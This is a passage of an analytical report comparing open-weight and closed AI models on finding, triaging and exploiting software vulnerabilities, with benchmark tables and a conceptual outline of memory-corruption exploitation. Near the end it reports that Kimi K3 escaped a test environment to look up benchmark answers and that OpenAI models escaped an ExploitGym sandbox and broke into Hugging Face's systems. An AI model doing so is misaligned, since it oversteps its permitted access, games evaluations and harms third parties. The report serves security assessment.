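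| DeepSeek V3.2 | open-weight | both | no | not attempted | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | open-weight | both | no | not attempted | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | open-weight | both | no | not attempted | 0 |

Models have improved since 2025, but by less than the headline figures suggest. Forescout chose the eight models from the previous year's best performers and other strong candidates, so they were always likely to fail less often than the original 50. They also had tools that the 2025 models lacked. The exercises come from public collections, so the models may have seen them in training.

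Open-weight and closed models did equally well on recognition. Both closed models that agreed to try the easier exploit succeeded, as did two of the five open-weight models. In the search, closed models succeeded in 4 of 15 attempts and open-weight models in 1 of 25. Kimi K2.5 matched Opus 4.6 on all four exercises but failed every search, reporting only flaws that didn't exist or couldn't be exploited. Opus found a flaw that Forescout's analysts had missed.

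That supports the idea that the gap grows with the size of the search, although each model had only five attempts. The exploit results may overstate the open-weight models' ability, because the targets were small training exercises rather than well-defended software. Forescout's test compares models at one point in time, so it doesn't show how many months the open-weight models lag.

### Searching a whole code base

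Closed models have now found previously unknown bugs on a large scale. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it could describe few of the model's finds because more than 99% were still unpatched. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has since reported that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed. Epoch AI found that the total number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

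To show that small models could search too, Fort built a simple scanner that gives a model one file at a time and then has it review its own findings. In Fort's *System Over Model*, gpt-oss-120b found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs when the scanner gave it the whole 1,653-line file. Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, which left hundreds of suspected bugs. His team examined the 30 to 40 most promising, and some were real, including one about 26 years old.

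This is a striking result for a weekend's work that cost less than $100. But the kernel scan used GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, and only the tests on single files used open-weight models. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the same scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. At first both seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw. A second run found it, but among so many false alarms that a reader could easily have overlooked it.

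*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of searches. It tested seven models on twelve components of the Windows kernel, supplied in compiled form without source code or hints about where the bugs were. The models could take the code apart, run programs on a test machine and watch what happened inside it. Each model had 3 million output tokens per component, and a bug counted only if it crashed a fresh machine and the model's explanation matched the crash. "Severe" bugs in the table are those that might let an attacker run code remotely or gain higher privileges.

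| Model | Type | Bugs found | Severe bugs | Found in the last third of the budget | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | closed | 116 | 24 | 43 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 56 | 18 | 14 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | closed | 25 | 5 | 1 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open-weight | 19 | 9 | 2 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 15 | 2 | 8 | $165 |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight | 13 | 5 | 5 | $386 |
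| GPT-6 Luna | closed, low-cost | 4 | 1 | 0 | $23 |

GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both beat Mythos Preview's score on CyberGym, but in Kim and colleagues' test they found only between a ninth and a sixth as many bugs as GPT-6 Sol. The gap between them and the other closed models was much smaller. DeepSeek found more severe bugs than Grok 4.7, at a fraction of the cost. Each model was run only once per component, so the ranking of the models that found 13 to 25 bugs could easily change in a repeat run.

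They also recorded which functions each model read, which bears on Fort's argument. The seven models together found bugs in 154 functions. GLM-5.3 read 113 of these but reported bugs in only 13, while Opus 5 read 90 and reported bugs in 52. GLM-5.3 also ran almost as many experiments as GPT-6 Sol (about 12,600 against 13,300) but caused only 76 crashes, against Sol's 431. So GLM-5.3's main difficulty came after it had reached the flawed code, when it either didn't recognize that the code might have a bug or couldn't trigger a crash to confirm it.

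Splitting a search into small pieces therefore helps only if the model can recognise flaws without hints and then confirm them. Fort's scanner might still do better than a model that plans its own search, because it makes the model examine every file. Nobody has yet run it with current open-weight models on a whole operating system and counted the confirmed bugs.

In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular tested Kimi K3 on FrontierCyber, its suite of open-ended vulnerability research tasks on real targets. K3 made progress, but neither it nor GLM-5.2 had a verified solve. Irregular noted that both models did relevant research but did not prove an effect on security. FrontierCyber therefore tests more than finding vulnerabilities, since a model that found a bug but couldn't exploit it would still score zero.

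The lag for search is uncertain, but the Windows test gives a minimum. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, and the version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the test came out in October. The lag in reaching 56 bugs was therefore more than two months, and the open-weight models in the test had not yet closed it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is newer than those models, might have narrowed the gap.

Lbath and colleagues estimate longer lags, based on dated reports of AI systems finding bugs in real software without human help. Open-weight models took about 10 months longer than the first AI system of any kind to get most of their reports right, and about 14 months longer to get about 90% right. The review treats both lags as upper bounds, because a model counts only once someone has used it and published the results. The 14-month estimate, for instance, rests on work with DeepSeek V4 Pro published in October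 2026, six months after the model's release. If the April version was already good enough, the lag was closer to eight months.

Neither standard measures how hard the bugs were to find. The hardest case in the review is code that experts and automated tools had already examined for years. Mythos Preview met the higher standard on such code in May 2026, and no open-weight model had done so by November 7. By then the lag was more than five months and still growing, at least as long as the lag of about five months for reproduction.

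Open-weight models can also find bugs that closed models miss, even though they lag overall. In the Windows comparison, the models found 70 different bugs that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one they had searched. More than one model found only 16 of these. GLM-5.3 found one in a function that all six other models had read early on without reporting the bug. Defenders who have scanned their code with the best closed model may still have bugs that an attacker could find with a weaker open-weight one.

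## Judging which vulnerabilities can be exploited

In Forescout's test, Kimi K2.5 searched for flaws but reported only ones that didn't exist or couldn't be exploited. Triage separates reports like these from useful ones.

Whoever does the triage first checks that the bug is real and that an outsider can reach it. Then they look for mitigations. Some programs keep a secret value next to a block of memory and shut down if an overflow changes it. With that protection, an attacker who sent the thumbnail program a long caption would crash it instead of taking control of it. Finally, they work out what an attacker would gain, which determines how urgent the fix is.

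### How false alarms swamp a list of reports

Suppose a program has 1,000 places where a flaw might be. Ten are truly vulnerable, and a model catches nine of them. If the model also raises false alarms on 10% of the 990 safe places, it adds 99 false reports:

share of reports that are real = 9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

A model that raises false alarms on only 1% of the safe places makes about 10 false reports, so the share of its reports that are real bugs rises to 9 / (9 + 9.9) ≈ 48%. Both models find the same number of bugs, but a user has to check 12 reports for every real bug with the first model and only about two with the second.

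This difference is hard to see in many tests because about half of their examples are vulnerable. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports results on 150 pieces of code, 78 of them vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 72 of the vulnerable pieces and wrongly flagged 31 of the 72 safe ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 70 and wrongly flagged 20. About 70% of Sonnet's reports and 78% of Gemini's were therefore real. If only one piece in 100 were vulnerable and the error rates stayed the same, only about 2% of Sonnet's reports and 3% of Gemini's would be real.

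F1, a common score that combines the share of real bugs caught with the share of flagged reports that are real, can mislead in the same way. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) notes that calling every report real earns an F1 of 0.841 out of 1 on its own test but saves an analyst no work.

### Telling a flaw from its fix

Showing a model the repaired version of a vulnerable function is a good way to expose false alarms. The two versions may differ by a single check, so a model that judges code by its general appearance will flag both.

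After Fort published his recognition test, a reader noticed that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then tested both versions on a set of mostly open-weight models, three times each. Every model found the flaw in the original. On the repaired version, gpt-oss-120b was right all three times, Qwen3 32B twice and Mistral's Codestral once. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-20b were wrong every time. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted 12 false alarms in 18 runs. The reason given was often that a length could be negative and so pass the new check, but the program stores it as a number that can't be negative.

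This false-alarm rate of two in three would probably be lower across a whole program, since most safe code looks less suspicious than a function that was vulnerable until someone added one line. The test included no leading closed models, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better.

Older studies suggest that the weakness is common. In *From Lab to Reality* (2025), four off-the-shelf models, including Mistral Small and Qwen2.5-Coder, told the vulnerable version from the patched one in fewer than 6% of pairs. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) offers an explanation. Models trained to label code without explaining their reasoning learned what vulnerable code tends to look like, so they also flagged patched code that looked the same. Models trained to reason step by step did much better.

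Fort also gave more than 25 models a short program that seems to put a user's input into a database command but discards the input. DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-20b correctly called it safe, while GPT-5.4 mini and most of the 13 Anthropic models got it wrong. Fort sees this as evidence that small open-weight models can beat the frontier. But one snippet isn't enough to rank models, since gpt-oss-120b had a perfect record on the FreeBSD function and failed here, while gpt-oss-20b did the reverse. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) compared 22 models on the larger public test that the snippet comes from and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, both closed, did best.

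### Judging reach and severity

Most programs include libraries that other people wrote. When someone discloses a flaw in a library, scanning tools flag every program that uses it, even if the program never calls the flawed part. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could sort these alerts. It collected 75 cases from real projects, and security experts decided whether each project was affected. In 53 cases it wasn't, usually because nothing in the project could reach the flawed code.

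| Model | Type | Affected projects caught | Alarms that were right | Right verdict and reason | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 88% | 76% | 76% | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 73% | 89% | 78% | $1.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 76% | 68% | 67% | $0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | closed | 53% | 79% | 67% | $0.27 |
| GLM-5.1 | open-weight | 68% | 78% | 75% | $0.10 |
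| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open-weight | 68% | 75% | 76% | $0.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 67% | 75% | 73% | $0.22 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | open-weight | 55% | 75% | 59% | $0.04 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | open-weight | 41% | 63% | 59% | $0.03 |

The best open-weight models came close to Opus 4.6, which caught about 19 of the 22 affected projects. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each caught 15. GLM-5.1's alarms were right about as often as Opus's, and all three models gave the right reason about equally often. Even the weakest open-weight model did much better than two ordinary scanning tools, whose alarms were right only about a quarter of the time.

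The gap may be wider on larger projects. V4-Pro's F1 fell from 83% on the smallest projects to 71% on the largest, where GPT-5.5 and Opus stayed near 85%. Software may explain part of this difference, because the closed models ran in their own developers' software and the open-weight models ran in a general-purpose tool. GPT-5.5 did worse when Shi and colleagues moved it to that tool.

Models have been tested much less on whether mitigations would block an attack. Fort asked seven models about the FreeBSD flaw, and all of them correctly answered that two common mitigations wouldn't stop an attacker. But he had already explained in the prompt why those mitigations didn't apply, so the models only had to draw the conclusion.

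Models are noticeably worse at judging severity, and they mostly err upwards. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight mostly older models on 240 reports from a platform that pays people for finding bugs. The closed GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B tied for first place, choosing the severity level that the vendor and the finder had agreed on in just under half of the cases. Always answering "medium" would have been right 39% of the time. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity bugs. Feng and colleagues point out that a high rating needs only one plausible route to serious harm, whereas a low one needs evidence that no worse route exists, which reports seldom contain.

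Newer models also tend to rate vulnerabilities as more severe than maintainers do. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

### When running the program settles the question

To confirm a suspected memory-corruption bug, a tester can run the program with a tool that stops it at the first illegal memory access. If the suspect input triggers the tool, the bug is real, and the tester doesn't have to trust the model's explanation. A working exploit against a normally configured copy also shows that an attacker can reach the bug, get past the mitigations and gain something.

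*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Among reports that maintainers had ruled on, those with AI-assisted reproductions had 2.25 times the odds of describing a valid bug. Using AI to write the report made no clear difference. AI-generated reproductions still need checking, because maintainers rejected 24% of them, compared with 5% of other reproductions.

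A genuine crash may be of little use to an attacker. Testers often call a function deep inside a program directly, with input that the rest of the program would never pass to it, so an attacker may have no way to trigger the crash. In other cases, an attacker can crash the program but do nothing more, as with the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

Logic flaws cause the opposite problem, because nothing crashes. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, that lets an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The library accepts the forged certificate and keeps running normally. A test can catch this kind of flaw only if someone has specified what the program should refuse, which is easy for forged certificates but much harder for a company's own rules about which employees may see which records.

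Semgrep warns that anyone who keeps only the bugs for which a model can write an exploit will discard real vulnerabilities, because a failed attempt is little evidence that a bug can't be exploited.

A model that triages suspected bugs by trying to reproduce or exploit them can't be much better at triage than it is at those tasks. How far open-weight models trail in this kind of triage therefore depends on how far they trail in reproducing bugs, which is about five months on CyberGym, or in writing exploits.

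### How many AI-found reports hold up

The largest count comes from Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), Claude models had found 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source software by November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

That rate is impressive, but it mostly measures whether reports are true. Anthropic counts a bug as confirmed even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. It also counts bugs that someone had already reported. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious, so a smaller share of the 31,590 unreviewed ones may be confirmed. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that without knowing the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output, outsiders can't tell how representative its best finds are.

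Fewer findings pass review as the criteria get stricter. Mythos Preview had rated all the findings that reviewers assessed by May as high or critical. About nine in ten were real, but Anthropic reported that only 62.4% deserved that rating. According to Garrity, only one of five findings reported in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a confirmed vulnerability. Of the others, three were false and one was a bug without security consequences.

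Garrity also doubts the overall rate because, about five months into the project, Anthropic's public list contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weak evidence that the findings were false, because a finding can also count as withdrawn when someone edits its details and it receives a new entry (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

An open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has reached a similar rate. Lbath and colleagues cite an October study in which 94.5% of its reports proved true when it worked inside published software on a company's real code. This shows that an open-weight model with good software around it can produce reports that are nearly all true. It doesn't show that the two models are equally good at triage, because the code and the reviewers were different.

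### Is there a lag in months?

No study has measured the lag for triage by giving open-weight and closed models with known release dates the same reports to judge. Lbath and colleagues come closest, but their upper bounds on the lag for confirming vulnerabilities are 10 and 14 months, the same as for finding them, and many of the same reports set the dates for both. The estimates also leave out real bugs that a model wrongly rejected.

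*VEX-Bench* gives a rough minimum for the open-weight lag in one part of triage, finding affected projects. None of the open-weight models it tested found as many as Opus 4.6. These included DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out at least eight weeks after Opus 4.6, so the lag was about two months or more. However, this estimate rests on a difference of four projects, and GLM-5.1 had already caught up with Opus 4.6 on the share of alarms that were correct.

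A proper test would give every model the same list of suspected bugs. Real bugs would be as rare in the list as they are in practice, and the false ones would include patched and unreachable code. The test would need hundreds of safe examples, because a model with a 1% false-alarm rate makes only about one mistake per hundred. The bugs would have to be new, since *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that high scores on public tests may reflect memory rather than reasoning. The test would also have to include older closed models, so that an open-weight model's score could be matched to the date when closed models scored as well.

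### Who bears the burden of false alarms

People often say that triage burdens defenders more than attackers. A maintainer has to deal with every report, while an attacker needs only one exploitable bug and can ignore the rest.

Suppose an attacker tells a model to report only high-confidence findings, and it catches five of the ten real bugs but raises false alarms on only 0.1% of the safe places. About five of its six reports are real. That is an excellent result for the attacker, but a defender using the same setting would leave five vulnerabilities in the program. Attackers can also test every report automatically on their own copy of the software, where a wrong guess wastes only computing time.

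Maintainers have struggled with bug reports. Curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after the share of reports it confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. Liu and colleagues note that the share had recovered to about 16% by April, and that by October curl's maintainer was calling the problem "high volume, high quality". Better models have therefore reduced false alarms but not maintainers' workload. Anthropic calls human triage the slowest step in its process, and some maintainers have asked it to report bugs more slowly.

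Maintainers don't answer every report, though. Liu and colleagues found that 62% of the reports of AI-discovered bugs had no clear verdict, partly because many were recent. Maintainers also took fewer steps to investigate these reports than comparable ones without known AI involvement. False alarms therefore keep real bugs waiting for review, and an attacker with a similar model may find those bugs in the meantime.

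Whoever sends a report can take over much of this work. Liu and colleagues checked and reproduced AI-discovered bugs before submitting 53 reports of them. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected two and hadn't decided on the other 14.

The claim is weaker for companies that scan their own code, because they can often skip judging exploitability. Adding a missing length check, for example, may take less time than working out whether an attacker could exploit its absence. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says patching went faster than in its open-source work largely because the companies were fixing their own code rather than relying on volunteers.

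An attacker has no copy to practise on if the target is a web service that runs only on the victim's servers, and the victim might notice each wrong guess. Attackers also need a bug that passes every step of triage, whereas a defender can fix one that passes only the first. An attacker with a copy of the software can make up for poor triage by having a model try to exploit every suspected bug, but only if the model can write working exploits.

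## Writing exploits for memory corruption

The thumbnail program crashes on a long caption because the overflow replaces data the program needs with nonsense. To take control, an attacker has to write a chosen value to a chosen location without crashing the program.

Whatever lies next to the caption may be useless to the attacker, who first influences how the program arranges its memory until the overflow lands on something useful, such as the recorded length of another block. If the attacker makes that length too large, the program will read and write past the end of that block too. This turns a single overflow into an exploit primitive the attacker can use repeatedly.

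The attacker then uses this first primitive to bypass the mitigations and build stronger primitives. A mistake at any point usually causes another crash, which gives little clue to what went wrong.

A high score on CyberGym, where a crash counts as success, is therefore weak evidence that a model can write exploits.

### Sixteen abilities between a bug and control

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, sorted the 16 abilities that their test checks on each of its 41 V8 bugs into five tiers.

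| Tier | What the model has to show | Abilities | How the software checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | its input reaches the flawed code | 2 | records which lines of V8 ran |
| Triggering | its input makes the flawed version misbehave | 3 | compares the flawed and repaired versions |
| Engine primitives | it can locate, forge, read and change objects inside the sandbox | 4 | sets challenges with random values |
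| General primitives | it can learn the memory layout, and read and write outside the sandbox | 5 | sets challenges with random values outside the sandbox |
| Control | it can redirect V8 and then run its own instructions (ACE) | 2 | picks a new target address and a new code word each time |

The model gets the flawed version of V8, the patch, a short description of the bug and ordinary debugging tools. It can submit work for grading any number of times, but the results show only which abilities the work has demonstrated. It has 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one action. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than money or time because prices differ about tenfold between the leading models, and a time limit would penalise models that run on slow servers.

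The targets are hard to exploit. V8 runs with its normal mitigations on, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working arbitrary code execution (ACE) exploit for one of these bugs, even after the patch is out.

A submission has to succeed under three different memory layouts to earn credit. Models submitted 429 exploits that contained fixed addresses, and none earned credit. The rule also stops a model from earning credit with addresses copied from a published exploit, although the model may still have learned general techniques from published exploits.

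Because the models are given the patch, they can reach the lowest tier mostly by reading it, and many patches include a test that triggers the bug. The results therefore apply to N-days, not zero-days.

Even an exploit that earns full marks on ExploitBench falls short of a usable attack. Cheng and colleagues compare ACE in V8 to taking control of one browser tab. A real attacker would also have to avoid security software, keep their access afterwards, and cope with victims who run different versions of Chrome, none of which ExploitBench covers.

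### Where each model stopped in May 2026

Lee and Brumley gave each model three attempts at each bug. For each tier, the table shows how many of the 41 bugs had at least one attempt that reached that tier. The last column covers only ACE, the higher of the two control abilities.

| Model | Type | Coverage | Triggering | Engine primitives | General primitives | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
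| GPT-5.5 | closed | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | open-weight | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | open-weight | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

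The open-weight models mostly stopped after triggering the bug. Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 bugs, not far behind Sonnet 4.6, but didn't turn any of them into an engine primitive. The larger publicly available closed models got one tier further, but only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox. It gained control of V8's execution flow on just one bug. When run in OpenAI's own coding software, it also achieved arbitrary code execution on that bug.

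Most models did best on bugs where V8 treats one type of data as another in WebAssembly, a compact format for running code in web pages. They did much worse on bugs in the compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. Those bugs make V8 produce wrong code that may not crash, and exploiting them requires working out how several rounds of optimisation interact. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds.

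Results also changed when Lee and Brumley had the testing software remind models to submit their work or keep going. Kimi K2.6 built engine primitives on three bugs instead of none, and GPT-5.5 on 22 instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its attempts ended in technical failures. A gap of a few bugs between two models may therefore come from how well the test setup suits each one.

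The 300-turn limit probably doesn't explain why the other models failed, because they gave up at many different points, often with plenty of turns left. The limit would still have stopped a model that worked at a third of Mythos Preview's speed, since Mythos Preview usually took 110 to 200 turns when it achieved ACE.

For one bug, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the public exploits worked only some of the time. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had once discussed the plan that Mythos Preview used, but dismissed it as too complex.

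An attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, compared with $6.49 for GLM-5.1. With three attempts at every bug, Mythos Preview cost about $1,400 for each bug on which it achieved ACE, far less than Google's reward. An attacker could run GLM-5.1 about 31 times for the price of one Mythos Preview attempt. But GLM-5.1 never got past the sandbox in 123 attempts, so there is no sign that more attempts would make up for its lower skill.

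### Kimi K3 in July

In the July assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models scored 76.2%. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 bugs, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. Shen reports an ExploitBench score of 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard's percentage is the average share of the 16 abilities that a model shows per bug. K3's 32% therefore means that it showed about 5 abilities per bug, not that it could exploit 32% of the bugs. GLM-5.2 showed about 4, and the leading models about 12.

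The two lowest tiers contain five abilities, or 31% of the total, so a model that triggered every bug in every way the grader checks and went no further would score about the same as K3. K3 probably failed to trigger some bugs and built primitives from others. Either way, its performance was much closer to the lowest tiers than its score of 32% might suggest.

The average also doesn't reliably show whether a model achieved ACE, because a model that showed every other ability on every bug would score 94%.

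K3 might still be able to exploit some bugs of this kind, even though it scored zero out of 41. A model that could exploit 7% of such bugs would have about a 5% chance of scoring zero. Even a low success rate matters to an attacker who can try many bugs cheaply, but 7% would still be far below the leading models' 49%.

One explanation suggested in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* is that K3 may owe some of its general ability to distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs).

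### Counting only finished exploits

ExploitBench covers a single program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) takes 520 of its 898 bugs from ordinary user programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel.

The two tests start and end at different points. ExploitGym gives the model an input that already triggers the bug but normally withholds the patch. It credits only a complete exploit that captures a secret, so a model that builds every primitive but fails at the last step gets no credit. The usual limit is two hours rather than a number of turns, which favours faster models.

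The biggest difference is that the main ExploitGym results come from targets with their mitigations switched off. Lee and Brumley consider a V8 exploit without mitigations roughly equivalent to the engine primitives in their own test. Wang and colleagues then reran the successful cases with mitigations on, and the last column shows the results.

| Model | Type | User programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Successes with mitigations on |
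|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | open-weight | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Mitigations stopped most of the exploits, though some would probably have failed on a second try anyway. Mitigations also widened the gap between models. Mythos Preview had about three times as many successes as GPT-5.4 without them and 15 times as many with them.

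One of GPT-5.4's V8 exploits shows how much work lies between causing a crash and gaining control. The input it received crashed only a debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error in the ordinary one. GPT-5.4 changed the input until V8 read memory it shouldn't have, used that to learn where things were in memory, gained the ability to read any address, and finally ran the program that reveals the secret. When Wang and colleagues switched the mitigations back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer complete the exploit.

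Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after concluding that a bug wasn't exploitable, which is why Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 found nearly all its exploits in the first half hour and made almost no progress in the next five and a half hours, so more time wouldn't have helped it much. Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits after the usual two-hour limit.

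Models that captured the secret often used a different bug from the one they were assigned. GPT-5.5 captured 210 secrets but used the assigned bug for only 120 of them, and GLM-5.1 used the assigned bug for four of its 11. Usually the model had found a more powerful flaw nearby. Excluding these cases makes sense when comparing models on the same task, but an attacker wouldn't care which bug worked.

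Two AI judges decide which bug a model used in its exploit. In a check of 58 exploits, one judge agreed with human experts on all 58 and the other on 56. Anthropic used a simpler check in a separate test of 18 known bugs. An exploit counted only if it worked on the vulnerable version of the software and failed on the patched one.

Wang and colleagues ran these tests with the developers' safety filters off. When they switched OpenAI's normal filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked the model before its first action in 88% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest.

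### GLM-5.3 gets past the sandbox

In August, within weeks of the Kimi K3 assessment, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's score. According to Z.ai's model card, both models have the same base model, so the whole gain came from further training.

A score of 54.4% is nearly 9 of the 16 abilities per bug, as many as the three tiers below the sandbox contain. Some of the increase may come from Z.ai's test method. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, and credited any ability the model showed in at least one of three attempts. The scores it lists for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match those from UK AISI and CAISI, so Z.ai probably took them from the July assessment rather than testing those models the same way.

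In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic provided outside evidence that GLM-5.3 could achieve arbitrary code execution (ACE). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410. A difference of six attempts is too small to show that either model is better.

These numbers don't show how many different bugs GLM-5.3 could exploit. If each bug had ten attempts, the 50 successes could have come from as few as five bugs. The conditions also seem to have been harder than in May. Lee and Brumley found that Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three attempts on the 18 bugs it could exploit, so it succeeded in at least 23% of all its attempts. In September it succeeded in 14%. The comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is still informative, but neither number should be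 compared with the results from May or July.

Anthropic also tested models on 100 tasks that required taking control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded. In a less formal trial, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown bugs in the JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

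That trial is probably the most worrying result, because the model had to find zero-days as well as exploit them. It is also a single case chosen by a company that competes with Z.ai, so it shows what GLM-5.3 can do at its best but not how often it succeeds.

GLM-5.3 was still well behind on ExploitGym, which includes many more bugs to exploit. Z.ai used 869 of the tasks and reported results for two time limits.

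| Model | Successes in two hours | Successes in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model in Z.ai's table | 216 | 293 |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 36 | 70 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 39 |

GLM-5.3 succeeded on 105 tasks, or 12%, a little below GPT-5.5's 13% in May and clearly below Mythos Preview's 17%. Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's normal speed, so the comparison with May is only approximate. Kimi K3 nearly doubled its successes when it had more time, which suggests that short limits understate what a patient attacker could do with it.

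### Moonshot's 81% and Kimi K3's zero

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's own exploit test, which seems hard to reconcile with the July assessment. Moonshot built the test from recently disclosed bugs in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. According to Maier, the model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to achieve arbitrary code execution with mitigations switched on. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

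Constantin reports 33.3% for K3, 81.0% for K3.1 Pro, 90.5% for the version that kept the security-related training data, and 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Much of the difference between 81% and zero arises because the scores belong to different models. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3, while the 81% is for its successor, K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the same model with far more training on top. GLM-5.3 was an earlier example of how much such training can add.

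The tests must also differ in difficulty, because K3 scored zero on one and 33.3% on the other. Every task on ExploitBench requires an escape from V8's sandbox, which only one public model had managed in May. Moonshot's targets have other defences, and some of the Node.js bugs may not involve memory corruption at all. Moonshot may also have picked bugs that people had already shown to be exploitable, which would raise every model's score.

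Other results fit this explanation. In Irregular's own tests, K3 solved some challenges in browser exploitation and memory corruption, and it completed 70 exploits on ExploitGym in Z.ai's six-hour runs. K3's zero in July therefore reflects a particularly well-defended target rather than an inability to write exploits.

The 81% still warrants caution. Moonshot hasn't released the test, so outsiders can't see which bugs it contains or how strictly the grader checks success. The bugs were public, and somebody may have published exploits for them. Constantin reports that K3 broke out of a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's models also escaped from a test, in ExploitGym, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

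The test also appears to be small. All four published percentages match a test of 21 tasks, with the models solving 7, 17, 18 and 19. A multiple of 21 would also fit, but if there were only 21 tasks, removing the security data lowered K3.1 Pro's score by two tasks. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the comparison is weak evidence that the removal worked at all.

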